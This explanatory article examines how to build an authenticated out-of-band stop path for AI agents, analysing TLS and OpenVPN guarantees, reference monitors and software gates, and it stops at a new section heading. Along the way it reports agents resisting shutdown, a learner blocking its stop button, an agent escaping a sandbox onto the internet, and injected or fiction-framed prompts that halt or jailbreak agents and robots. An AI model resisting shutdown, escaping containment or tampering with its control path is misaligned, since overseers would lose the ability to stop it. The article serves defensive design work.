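# Fixed, Cryptographically Authenticated Channels as an Out-of-Band Control Path for AI Agents

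## What is an out-of-band control path, and why should no part of it be learned?

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or machinery. Its operator needs a way to pause, restrict or stop it. The control path is everything between the operator's decision to do so and the effect on the agent: the sender, the channel that carries the command, the receiver, and the enforcement point, where the command takes effect.

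One way to build such a path is to keep trained models out of it. Every part is then a fixed component, meaning ordinary code or circuitry that engineers designed and that training does not change. The command travels through a tunnel, an encrypted and authenticated connection between two endpoints across a network that neither has to trust. TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, and OpenVPN, an open-source program for virtual private networks, both create tunnels.

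Suppose a company runs an agent on a rented server to read suppliers' emails, place orders and pay invoices. A small separate controller can block the server's network traffic, revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, or switch off the server's power. An operator in the company's office reaches the controller through a tunnel. The agent has no account on the controller and no route to it.

### In-band and out-of-band

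An out-of-band command takes a route that the agent's work does not use and that the agent cannot reach. If the company did without the controller and had the operator type "stop" into the agent's chat window, the command would be in-band, because it would arrive through the same inputs or connection that the agent uses for its work.

Both terms come from telephony. When AT&T automated American long-distance calls in the mid-twentieth century, its exchanges controlled the lines with audible tones sent over the same circuits as the callers' voices. A tone of 2600 hertz marked a line as free. The equipment could not distinguish an exchange's tone from a caller's imitation, and some people learned to whistle it. From the 1960s on, hobbyists and fraudsters built "blue boxes" that generated the whole set of tones, and used them to make free calls. The telephone companies responded by moving the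 control signals to a separate digital network that callers could not reach. The standard for that network, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), dates from the 1970s, and by the 1980s blue boxes were mostly useless.

SS7 has a different weakness, which Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the British communications regulator, traces to the designers' assumption that every operator on the network was trustworthy. The protocol has neither authentication nor encryption, according to *SS7*, a briefing from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. That mattered less while the members were state telephone companies. Later, some operators began to lease their network addresses to outsiders, and anyone with such an address may be able to locate a phone, divert its text messages or disrupt a network. Firewalls are only a partial defence because some harmful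 messages have the same form as legitimate ones. Ofcom banned new leases in April 2025 and gave most existing ones a year to end. In November 2026 EPIC, an American privacy organisation, released a 2022 US government report on weaknesses in SS7 and wrote that attackers were still exploiting them.

Separation stopped callers from sending control signals, but it didn't stop other people with access to the signalling network from doing so. An agent's control path faces both problems. Separation keeps the agent's output from being mistaken for a command, but the controller still has to verify who it is communicating with.

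### Why a learned part is a poor place for a stop function

A "stop" in the chat window reaches the agent as more text for the model to process. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether an agent obeys a halt delivered as text. The agent runs a harmless health check on a server, and after its first or second command the experimenters either append a halt to the command's output or insert one into the conversation. The agent passes if it issues no further commands. The paper calls only the halt in the command output "in-band", but both versions depend on the model responding as intended, and it takes an experiment to find out whether it will. With a relay that cuts the power, an engineer can tell from the circuit diagram whether it will work, assuming no part is broken.

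A neural network's code describes how to multiply and add numbers, but the network's behavior depends on the numbers themselves. Training produces these numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from them how the network will respond to an input it has never met. For example, robots that plan with language models rejected openly malicious commands, but Barez and colleagues got them to do hazardous things by presenting the request as fiction (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake.

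Training can also work against the button. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it collects more reward, and an agent that somebody has switched off collects none. Orseau and Armstrong drew attention to the consequence in 2016, and it has become known as the big red button problem. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain how it could arise by accident. A robot that tries out random actions happens to block the way to its stop button. That trial runs longer and earns more, so the learning rule strengthens the actions that led to it. The rule in their example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s and corrects it after every step:

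Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula has no term for a button, but if interruption leads to states with little reward, their low values spread step by step to earlier states, and an action that prevents the interruption ends up with the higher estimate.

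In Riedl and Harrison's simulated grid, the agent gets 10 points for each step it spends in a goal cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. Over a trial of 1,000 steps, it earns 9,967 points if nobody interrupts it and 5,655 if interruptions begin only after training has ended. An agent still in training could gain roughly the difference of 4,312 points, about 43% of the uninterrupted score, by disabling the button, less the few steps that this takes. The agent that had finished training did not resist. The danger therefore depends on whether the agent experiences interruptions while it is still learning, and *Governed Individuation* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents may do, notes that agents increasingly learn while deployed. Research on resistance to shutdown also extends beyond toy grids. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, includes a procedure for classifying why an agent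 carried on after a shutdown order.

Some remedies change the learner. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a modified learning rule can make an agent safely interruptible, though Riedl and Harrison object that the rule works only if one parameter changes slowly enough, on a schedule that has to be found by trial and error. Their own remedy switches the interrupted agent to a simulation in which the rewards continue. A fixed, separate controller leaves the learner as it is and puts the button out of its reach, but this does not fully solve the problem. As Riedl and Harrison point out, an agent can discover, without knowing about the button, that locking a door or disabling the operator makes the trial last longer.

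### The reference monitor

Computer security had to contain untrusted programs long before anyone worried about learned ones. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that users with different security clearances had to share, any one of whom might run a hostile program. The report built its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements:

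- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it, with no way round.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson used a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, as an example of a system that fails these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check during most of its own work on a program's behalf. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into the operating system more than once.

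On the rented server, the agent is the program to contain. If all its traffic has to pass through a gateway that the controller commands, the gateway is always in the way, but a forgotten second network connection would let the agent bypass it. If the agent can find the controller's administrator password in a shared folder, the controller is not tamper-proof. A large neural network anywhere in the control path fails the size requirement, and heavy testing does not make up for this. Testers of the time, whom Anderson calls "tiger teams", tried to break into systems to find their flaws, and Anderson concluded that when such a team fails, the security of the system is unknown. A learned stop function that has passed all its tests is in much the same position.

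### Two meanings of "verified"

People who work on such systems use the word "verified" in two senses. A receiver verifies a message by using a cryptographic key to check that the message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way. An engineer verifies a program by proving that it has a stated property under stated assumptions, and a computer now usually checks the proof.

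Authenticating messages and verifying the controller's software are separate tasks. A controller that checks every key correctly may still crash on a genuine stop command, and one whose code has been fully proved correct will still accept commands from a thief who holds the operator's key. TLS and OpenVPN authenticate messages, so their use is no evidence that anyone has proved the controller's software correct. Anderson already separated the two tasks. He asked for a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the implementation matched it, but assumed that user authentication and communications protection were handled outside the reference monitor. *Governed Individuation* combines both in one design. A cryptographic digest fixes the agent's identity when it starts, only a change signed by the operator can widen its authority, and a proof shows that learning cannot widen it.

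### The four links

A stop command works only if someone decides to send it, the channel delivers it, the enforcement point carries it out, and the agent's activity ceases. The chance that all four happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If an enforcement point fails one time in ten, the operator has at most a 90% chance of stopping the agent, even if the tunnel delivers 9,999 commands out of 10,000.

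The case for using learned components is strongest in the decision to intervene, since a trained monitor might notice much that a fixed rule misses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "oversight layer" with a monitoring system, which detects when somebody should intervene, and an interface for intervening. A learned monitor can alert a human operator while the path from the operator onwards stays fixed. The paper also allows a trusted automated system to take the human's place, and if that system is a trained model, the path begins with a learned component.

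The channel is the link that a tunnel secures, and SS7 is the example of a channel that doesn't check senders. For the enforcement point, it matters where the keys are held. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a gateway through which an agent must send every request to its model provider. The gateway holds the provider's access key and the agent never does, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway. "Out-of-band" has a looser sense here, because the agent's work passes through the gateway, but the agent cannot change the rules that govern it.

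Effect is the easiest link to overlook. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In all three trials, when testers interrupted a 30-second command from the keyboard, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Cutting the server's power would have ended that command, but it would not recall an order that a supplier has already received. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that an agent may have delegated work to another agent or scheduled it for later, and that stopping the agent could even trigger a new task if another program is set to start one when the agent's regular signal stops. It proposes keeping records of everything an agent starts and disabling any such trigger before stopping the agent.

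### The state of the direct evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which an operator stops a deployed learned agent through a TLS or OpenVPN tunnel. The closest test is in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026), where a neural network on a desktop computer steered a miniature vehicle, a separate controller on the vehicle drove the motors, and an operator held a gamepad with a brake button. The operator never had to intervene during the twelve sessions, which totaled about twelve minutes of driving, so the results show little about the brake. The brake was also in-band, because the gamepad fed into the computer that ran the network and its commands crossed the same Wi-Fi link. A timer on the vehicle's controller sets the speed to zero when no fresh command arrives for half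 a second. It triggered during the longest gap in the camera images, and the vehicle coasted until they resumed.

Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, tested a stop button much more extensively, on a rescue robot. A handheld sender transmits the button's state over three kinds of radio link, and a board on the robot cuts power to the motors if it receives no signal for 300 milliseconds. The team toggled the button 1,000 times in each of five settings. They measured how quickly power returned after a release, because the voltage takes time to drain after a cut. The average delay was 8 milliseconds with a clear line of sight, 33 through a building wall, and 249 when only the slowest radio was on; the longest single delay was 268. No trained model controlled the robot and nobody tried to interfere with the signal, so the test supports the reliability of a simple separate stop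 link but does not show whether the link is secure.

Work on the tunnels themselves has had other aims. *Performance Analysis of OpenVPN on a Consumer Grade Router* (2025) measured delay and packet loss through OpenVPN on an old home router with a 200-megahertz processor, with no agent at either end. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) ran a robot's control link over TLS to find out what an eavesdropper could learn. The encryption hid the commands, but the pattern of the traffic still revealed which movements the robot was making, even when the network lost half the packets. This leak is minor for a stop path, because authenticity and timely delivery matter far more for a stop command than secrecy does.

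For agents that work with data, the evidence comes from gateways. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) enforced data rules at a tool boundary outside the agent's reasoning. Four final answers still contained an exact value that the agent had reconstructed without ever having it in its context. In a separate trial, the row counts of filtered results leaked information. These leaks are only weak evidence against stopping an agent at the same boundary, because cutting off its network access is much simpler to enforce than limits on what it can infer.

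## What does a TLS or OpenVPN tunnel guarantee about a command?

Suppose the operator in the company's office types STOP on a laptop to stop the purchasing agent. The command travels to the controller over the internet, through cables and routers run by strangers. The laptop is the TLS client, because it opens the connection, and the controller is the server. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, assumes an attacker with complete control of the network, who can read, alter, delay, repeat or discard anything that passes. To counter this attacker, TLS first runs a handshake, in which the two ends identify themselves and agree on keys, and then uses those keys to protect each message.

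### The handshake

The laptop begins with a message called ClientHello, which contains a random number, a list of the ciphers that the laptop supports, and a key share. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The laptop picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The controller picks a secret b and returns the remainder of gᵇ. Each side then raises the share it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same number:

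(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

An eavesdropper sees both shares, but nobody knows a practical way to compute gᵃᵇ from them on an ordinary computer if the numbers are large enough. Many connections apply the same principle to points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. The 2026 revision forbids either side from reusing a key share in another connection. If both sides also erase their temporary secrets, someone who steals the controller's long-term key next month cannot decrypt commands recorded this month.

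The key exchange alone does not authenticate either side. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the laptop and another with the controller, and read everything that passes between them. Certificates prevent this. In a certificate, an organisation that both sides trust (a certificate authority) vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The controller sends its certificate, then a signature over the whole handshake up to that point, made with the matching private key. If an attacker has replaced the controller's key share, the signature covers a transcript with the original share, but the laptop checks it against a transcript with the substitute, so the check fails and the laptop ends the connection.

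The controller then sends a Finished message containing a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the shared secret can compute. The code again covers the whole handshake and confirms that both sides hold the same keys. It also reveals whether an attacker has edited the list of ciphers to push them towards a weaker one.

TLS makes the client's certificate optional, and an online shop usually doesn't request one, so the customer's browser checks the shop's certificate but the shop doesn't check the customer's. A controller set up this way could verify its callers' identities no better than an SS7 exchange can. The controller therefore has to request a certificate from the laptop, which responds with its certificate, a signature and a Finished message.

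Even then, the application, not TLS, must determine what a certificate entitles its holder to do. The handshake can establish that the laptop holds the private key for "operator 3", but the controller's own program must check whether operator 3 may stop this agent. TLS alone also doesn't show whether the controller has accepted the laptop's certificate; the laptop can confirm this only from a reply by the controller's program.

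Both sides now derive their working keys. A hash-based function mixes the result of the key exchange into a series of secrets, and the last of these, the main secret, yields the secret for everything that the client sends:

client traffic secret = Derive-Secret(main secret, "c ap traffic", ClientHello … server Finished)

The third argument covers all the handshake messages from the ClientHello to the controller's Finished. These include both sides' random numbers, so every connection gets different keys. A second label, "s ap traffic", gives the controller's messages a separate secret. The two sides compute an encryption key and a fixed starting value (the IV) from each traffic secret.

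The handshake takes one round trip across the network before the laptop can send STOP. A client that has connected before can avoid that delay with a mode called 0-RTT, which sends data in the first transmission. But an attacker can record that transmission and send it again, and the server can't reliably detect the repeat without storing what may be an impractical amount of information. A repeated RESUME could restart an agent that the operator has since stopped, though a repeated STOP may do little harm.

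### The command as a record

TLS packs the command into a record. The plaintext consists of the four letters and one byte for the type of content. A cipher of the kind called AEAD (authenticated encryption with associated data) encrypts these five bytes and usually appends a 16-byte tag. With a five-byte header in front, the whole record is 26 bytes long. The computation is:

nonce = IV XOR sequence number

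ciphertext and tag = AEAD-Encrypt(key, nonce, header, plaintext)

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The sequence number starts at 0 and rises by one with each record. The laptop never transmits it, because both sides keep count.

Suppose STOP is record 5. If an attacker flips one bit of it, the tag no longer matches. If the attacker replays it, the tag doesn't match either, because the controller is now using the nonce for record 6. Deleting record 4 has the same result, because the controller then checks record 5 with the nonce for record 4. In all these cases the controller must close the connection. An attacker on the route can therefore end a connection by inserting one bad record, and the operator has to reconnect before sending anything else.

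If an attacker cuts off the end of the conversation, no later record arrives to reveal the gap. TLS therefore marks the end with a closing message, close_notify. If the connection ends without one, the controller cannot determine whether it received everything the laptop sent.

The sequence number counts records but doesn't show when they were sent. An attacker can hold STOP back for ten minutes, and the controller will accept it if the connection is still open. The strict order can add to the delay, because STOP has to wait if the network is holding up an earlier message, such as a request for a status report.

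Encryption hides a record's contents but, by default, not its length, so an observer may be able to tell RESUME from STOP because it is two letters longer. Rescorla warns that messages are especially easy to distinguish when only a few are possible, as on a control path. Padding hides the length but not when the operator sent the message.

TLS relies on its transport to deliver data complete and in order. On the internet this is normally TCP, which numbers the data and resends whatever the other side doesn't acknowledge. The acknowledgement usually comes from the receiving computer's operating system. It shows that STOP reached the controller's machine, but the controller's program may have stopped working and never read the command.

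### What OpenVPN builds on top

OpenVPN uses TLS to agree on keys and then carries whole network packets, so the laptop and the controller can communicate as if they were on one private network. *OpenVPN Wire Protocol*, an unfinished draft by OpenVPN developers Schwabe, Sommerseth and Karger, describes the format. A control channel carries the TLS handshake and settings, and a data channel carries users' traffic. Both share a single connection, and the first five bits of each packet's header show which channel it belongs to. Despite the names, the operator's STOP normally travels through the data channel, because it is ordinary traffic. The control channel has a HALT message, but it has no effect on an agent and instead ends the VPN session and tells the client's software not to reconnect.

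OpenVPN often runs over UDP, which sends packets without checking that they arrive. TLS needs reliable delivery, so OpenVPN adds a reliability layer to its control channel. The sender numbers packets consecutively from 0, the receiver acknowledges them individually, and the sender retransmits any that are not acknowledged.

The data channel has no layer that resends lost packets, as *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) also notes. OpenVPN's documentation explains that a TCP connection inside the tunnel already resends lost data, and a second layer doing the same underneath could conflict with it. Whether a lost STOP is resent therefore depends on how the program sent it. If the program uses TCP inside the tunnel, TCP resends the command. If it uses a single UDP packet, the command is lost, and neither OpenVPN nor UDP reports the loss.

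After the TLS handshake, both ends extract 256 bytes of key material from the session and divide them into separate data channel keys for each direction. In the current formats, each data packet carries a number, the encrypted contents and a 16-byte tag that authenticates both.

OpenVPN is less strict about order than TLS, because packets sent over UDP often overtake one another. The receiver applies these rules:

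- It accepts a packet whose number is higher than any it has received so far.
- It accepts a packet with a lower number only if the number lies within a set distance of the highest, and only if no more than a set time has passed since a higher-numbered packet arrived. The defaults are 64 packets and 15 seconds.
- It rejects any packet that it has already accepted.

An operator might send RESUME and then STOP a second later, each in its own UDP packet. If the packets arrive in reverse order, both still have valid tags and neither is a repeat, so the controller receives STOP before RESUME and the agent keeps running. TCP inside the tunnel would restore the order. The rules also set no general time limit. If no packet with a higher number has arrived in the meantime, the receiver accepts a delayed packet for as long as the keys remain valid.

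OpenVPN can check packets before they reach its TLS code, using a key that the administrator has already installed at both ends. With the option tls-auth, every control packet carries an authentication code computed with that key, and the receiver discards any packet whose code is wrong. Schwabe and colleagues value this because it shields what they call the "notoriously dangerous" programs that read TLS messages and certificates. The option tls-crypt also encrypts the control packets, which hides the certificates. With either option, all clients usually share one key, so one stolen laptop removes the extra protection for everyone, though the thief would still have to pass the TLS handshake. A later version, tls-crypt-v2, gives each client its own key.

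OpenVPN in TLS mode requires a certificate from the server but not from the client, and Schwabe and colleagues strongly recommend a password for clients without a certificate. They also advise organisations to run their own certificate authority. A public authority issues certificates to many unrelated customers, which can make it easy for an impostor to pose as either end of the tunnel.

OpenVPN's keepalive setting detects a dead link. With the common values 10 and 60, each end sends a ping when it has sent nothing else for 10 seconds, and the client restarts its connection when it has received nothing for 60 seconds. The server waits 120 seconds. These timeouts are much slower than the rescue robot's stop link, which cut the motors after 300 milliseconds without a signal. Restarting the connection also has no effect on the agent unless someone has programmed the controller to react to it.

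Encryption does not conceal that a tunnel exists. Xue and colleagues worked with a regional internet provider serving about a million people to try to recognise OpenVPN connections from byte patterns, packet sizes and server responses. They identified 1,718 of 2,000 connections made from their own test machine, and their probes could identify servers even when these used OpenVPN's optional defence against probing. A network operator can therefore find and block a tunnel without reading the commands inside it.

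### The chance of forging a command

An attacker without the keys can still send random packets and hope that one of them happens to carry a valid tag. A 128-bit tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose that the tag is ideal, so that the attacker can do no better than guess. A million forged packets a second for a year add up to about 3.2 × 10¹³ attempts, and the probability that at least one succeeds is about

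3.2 × 10¹³ / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

For real ciphers, cryptographers have proved upper limits that are less favourable. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, collect them. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, one of the ciphers in TLS 1.3, the limit is

P ≤ v (L + 1) / 2¹⁰³

where v is the number of attempts and L is the length of the longest message in blocks of 16 bytes. For packets of about 1,500 bytes, L can be rounded up to 128. The same year of guessing then has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 2.5 quadrillion. This is about four billion times the ideal figure and still negligible. For another common cipher, AES-GCM, the limit for a single key is 2v(L + 1)/2¹²⁸, which gives about 2 × 10⁻²³. These are ceilings on what an attacker could achieve, and no known attack need come close to them. They do assume that the underlying cipher has no weakness of its own,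 which advances in cryptanalysis could change.

The length of the tag matters more than the choice between these two ciphers. TLS 1.3 also permits AES-128-CCM-8, whose tag is only 64 bits. The year of guessing would have about a one in 600,000 chance of success against an ideal tag of that length. Günther and colleagues give an example with a much stricter target, a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰, which allows only 2¹³ (8,192) attempts against AES-128-CCM-8.

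In practice, a forger would rarely get so many attempts. TLS over TCP ends the session at the first record that fails authentication, so an attacker gets only one guess per set of keys. OpenVPN over UDP has to tolerate bad packets, because otherwise anyone could break the tunnel by sending one. Schwabe and colleagues set the limit at 2³⁶ failed packets, or about 69 billion. An attacker sending a million forgeries a second would reach it in 19 hours. An attacker is far more likely to succeed with a stolen key or a flaw in the code.

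### What the formal proofs cover

A strong cipher offers little protection if an attacker can rearrange the messages around it so that the controller mistakes one session for another. Researchers have used formal verification to look for such faults in TLS, and *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster et al., 2025) surveys the results.

One team used Tamarin, a tool that works in a symbolic model, where encryption is assumed to be perfect. The attacker can intercept, repeat and recombine messages without limit, but can decrypt one only with the right key. The tool either finds a sequence of messages that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. The team modelled draft 21 of TLS 1.3, focusing on the handshake, and verified the draft's stated security requirements. They also found an undesired behaviour that affected strong authentication in some implementations. Because the design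 was still open, their work strongly influenced the final version.

A second team analyzed draft 18 of TLS 1.3 without the simplifying assumption that encryption is perfect. They used CryptoVerif, which works in a computational model, where messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with realistic computing power. The proof limits the attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions about the ciphers and signatures. It was the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for a model of TLS 1.3. The team also built a symbolic model in ProVerif and evaluated it against vulnerabilities that had come up during the protocol's design.

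Both proofs are about models of the protocol, and a program can differ from its model. A third team narrowed this gap by writing a reference implementation of the record protocol and its cryptographic algorithms in F*, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. Their proof applies only to that implementation, so a company that uses another TLS library cannot rely on it. The proof for an earlier F* implementation, of TLS 1.2, did not cover attacks that infer secrets from how long a computation takes.

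Another reason for caution is that TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts, so neither draft 18 nor draft 21 is the text that programmers finally implemented. Rescorla describes the 2026 revision as a minor update, so its changes are unlikely to undermine the earlier results, but the proofs themselves don't establish this.

WireGuard, a newer VPN protocol, is easier to analyse because its design is small, with a fixed set of ciphers and no negotiation. In 2019 Lipp, Blanchet and Bhargavan used CryptoVerif to analyse the entire protocol, including the packets that carry users' data. They proved message secrecy, mutual authentication and resistance to replay, among other properties, under standard assumptions about the key exchange, the cipher and the hash function. A single proof therefore covers a command sent over WireGuard, from the handshake to the data packet.

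None of these proofs covers all of OpenVPN. If OpenVPN runs TLS 1.3 in its control channel, the results for the TLS handshake are relevant to that part, but they do not extend to OpenVPN's data packets, replay window or tls-crypt wrapping. A proof for these parts would need an exact description of them, and Basin and colleagues identify the lack of such descriptions as a general obstacle to verifying internet protocols. The OpenVPN developers' draft still has "TBD" under all three headings of its cryptography chapter and refers readers to the existing programs for the details.

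### Guarantees and gaps

The table assumes that the code is sound, the keys are secret, and the controller requires a certificate from the operator's laptop. The last two rows are beyond what any tunnel can guarantee.

| Property of the command | TLS 1.3 over TCP | OpenVPN data channel over UDP |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: it came from the holder of a particular key | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Integrity: nobody altered it | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
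| Secrecy: nobody else can read it | Guaranteed for the content, but not for length (without padding) or timing | Guaranteed for the content, but not for length or timing |
| No replay: the receiver accepts it only once | Guaranteed, except in 0-RTT mode | Guaranteed |
| Order: it arrives in the sequence in which the operator sent it | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed, unless the program inside the tunnel uses TCP |
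| Delivery: it arrives at all | Not guaranteed; TCP resends lost data but cannot cross a blocked link | Not guaranteed; OpenVPN does not resend it |
| Timeliness: it arrives soon enough | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Sound judgement by the sender | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Obedience by the receiver | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

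## How does a separate channel compare with control by software alone?

A tunnel can carry a genuine STOP to the rented server, but the program that receives it determines what happens next. Suppose the company saves the cost of a separate controller by running everything on the agent's own server. It could pass the command to the model as text, alongside the suppliers' emails the model already reads. It could add a stop routine to the agent's program, using ordinary code that checks for a stop before each action. Or it could run a second program, called a gate, under its own user account and set up the server so that every email, order and payment has to pass through the gate.

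The tunnel can be identical in all three cases. A stop command in the model's inputs works only if the model complies. A stop routine works without the model's compliance, but only if the agent's program is intact. A gate can still work after the agent has altered its own program, but not after the agent has taken over the operating system that separates the gate from that program, or has found another way out of the server.

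### A stop request that the agent reads

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KillBench to measure how often text on a web page can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task. The agents browse websites in a sandbox, and the second page each one opens contains a message meant to stop it. The 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, are worded to make models less likely to refuse them at the outset. Four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6) ran in three set-ups: text only, images, and prior instructions to ignore any such message. A version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training ran in a fourth set-up.

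A run counts as a success if the agent stops as soon as it encounters the message. Some agents refuse the task before they get that far, so Lee and colleagues leave those runs out of the total:

halt rate = runs halted at the message / (all runs − runs refused earlier)

The average halt rate over the thirteen combinations of model and set-up depended on the kind of message. It was 47.1% for a message chosen by an automated search, 46.3% for a handwritten command, 22.6% for a legal warning, and 3.7% for a string of characters optimised against a different model. The highest single result was 98.1%, for Grok-4.3 with images. Averaged over all four messages, the rate was 8.9% for Gemma 4 and 46.2% for GPT-5.2. When the agent had instructions to ignore such messages, even the most effective one averaged only 16.4%.

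The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 harmless tasks with no message on the page, 22.0% with the message from the automated search, and 0.8% with the handwritten command.

These rates do not carry over directly to a company that wants to stop its own agent. In KillBench, the message comes from a website's owner, who is a stranger to the agent, and a model may give more weight to a message from its operator. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues ensured that the message reached every agent that got far enough, which a real deployment can't guarantee. They tested only web agents and ran each combination once. Still, the rates differed greatly between models. A message that nearly always stops one model may leave another running, so the company would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

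If the message does work, anyone who can write to the agent's inputs can also send it. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a home robot whose microphone feeds a written transcript to a model that chooses the robot's actions. They added safety warnings of up to five words to the transcript, as if somebody in the room had spoken them. With the six most effective phrases, one warning made the robot stop in 38% to 74% of trials, depending on the model. Three different warnings in a row made it stop in 79% to 98%.

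When the models stopped, they were doing what a robot should do when a person shouts a warning, but a transcript doesn't show whether the voice came from a colleague or a hidden loudspeaker. Safety training was not the main cause of the stops. Qwen3-VL, one of the models, stopped in 13.8% of trials, and a version with that training removed stopped in 14.5%.

Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of instructions, one of which told the models to trust the audio. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average stop rate for the five strongest phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but the models then also ignored nearly all genuine hazards. Under this instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, yet in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task, so the attacker still delayed the robot.

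Giving the operator's words a separate route helped with fewer drawbacks. Averaged over all phrases and instructions, warnings stopped the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the operator's instructions came as typed text and only the speech in the room came as audio, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when everything came as audio. The separation was partial because the model still processed both. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before transcription or a hardware interlock, but they did not test any.

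A tunnel that ends in the model's inputs has both weaknesses. It authenticates the operator's STOP command in transit, but then delivers it to the model as text, alongside other text that strangers may have written.

### A stop routine within the agent's reach

A stop routine has ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether to stop. Many agent frameworks provide a hook for this purpose, which lets the developer's code run just before each tool call and refuse it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a proposal for agents that pause before risky actions, recommends hooks over written instructions because text that misleads the model does not change the code in the hook.

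In Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* (2026), people tried to talk an agent into misusing its tools for a $5,000 bounty. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive policy enforced by a hook. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, so speed is no great obstacle. Uchibeke's company, APort, does business in this field.

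The attackers in that test used persuasion. Uchibeke's guarantee assumes that the agent's framework always calls the hook, and it excludes attacks on the running framework. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) regard this as the decisive gap, because anything that can influence the agent's process can also reach a control inside it.

Which side is right depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only name a tool and fill in its parameters cannot change the hook, but one that can write and run code in the same process as the hook may be able to, and many agents are built to run code. Models have interfered with their shutdown mechanisms in published tests. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* quotes a figure of 79 out of 100 tests from a risk-management guide by the University of California, Berkeley.

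### OpenVPN is software too

An OpenVPN endpoint on the rented server is an ordinary process with a key file, a configuration file and entries in the operating system's routing table. Some agents have administrator rights so that they can install software, and those rights also let them stop the process, read its key file and change its routes.

An attacker on the internet still has almost no chance of forging a STOP command. But encryption protects the command only as far as the endpoint, which decrypts it and passes it on. If the endpoint runs on a system where the agent has administrator rights, the agent can switch off the stop routine even though the channel is secure.

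For the tunnel to provide independent control, the agent must be unable to reach any of the following:

- The keys at both ends. With the operator's key, the agent could send its own RESUME. With the controller's key, it could pose as the controller and confirm a stop that never happened.
- The endpoint process and the gate behind it. The agent must have no permission to stop them, replace them or write to their memory.
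- The routing. All the agent's traffic has to pass through the gate, and the agent must be unable to add another route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and opening only the destinations that the agent needs. Such a barrier needs testing, since an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).
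- The configuration, including the list of certificates that entitle their holders to send STOP and the rule for what a stop blocks.
- The updates. Whoever supplies the next version of the endpoint, or of a library that it uses, can change everything else on this list. An agent that maintains the company's software may have this access as part of its normal work.

These conditions are about permissions, so a different VPN program would not change them. They are also why a gate on the agent's own server can be better than a hook without being fully independent. The gate's user account keeps the agent away from the gate's files and memory, but the operating system enforces that boundary, and both programs depend on the operating system. A separate processor or chip can remove this dependence. Several published gates use separate processes and credentials instead, and their tests show roughly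 how much protection that provides.

### Gates that every action must pass

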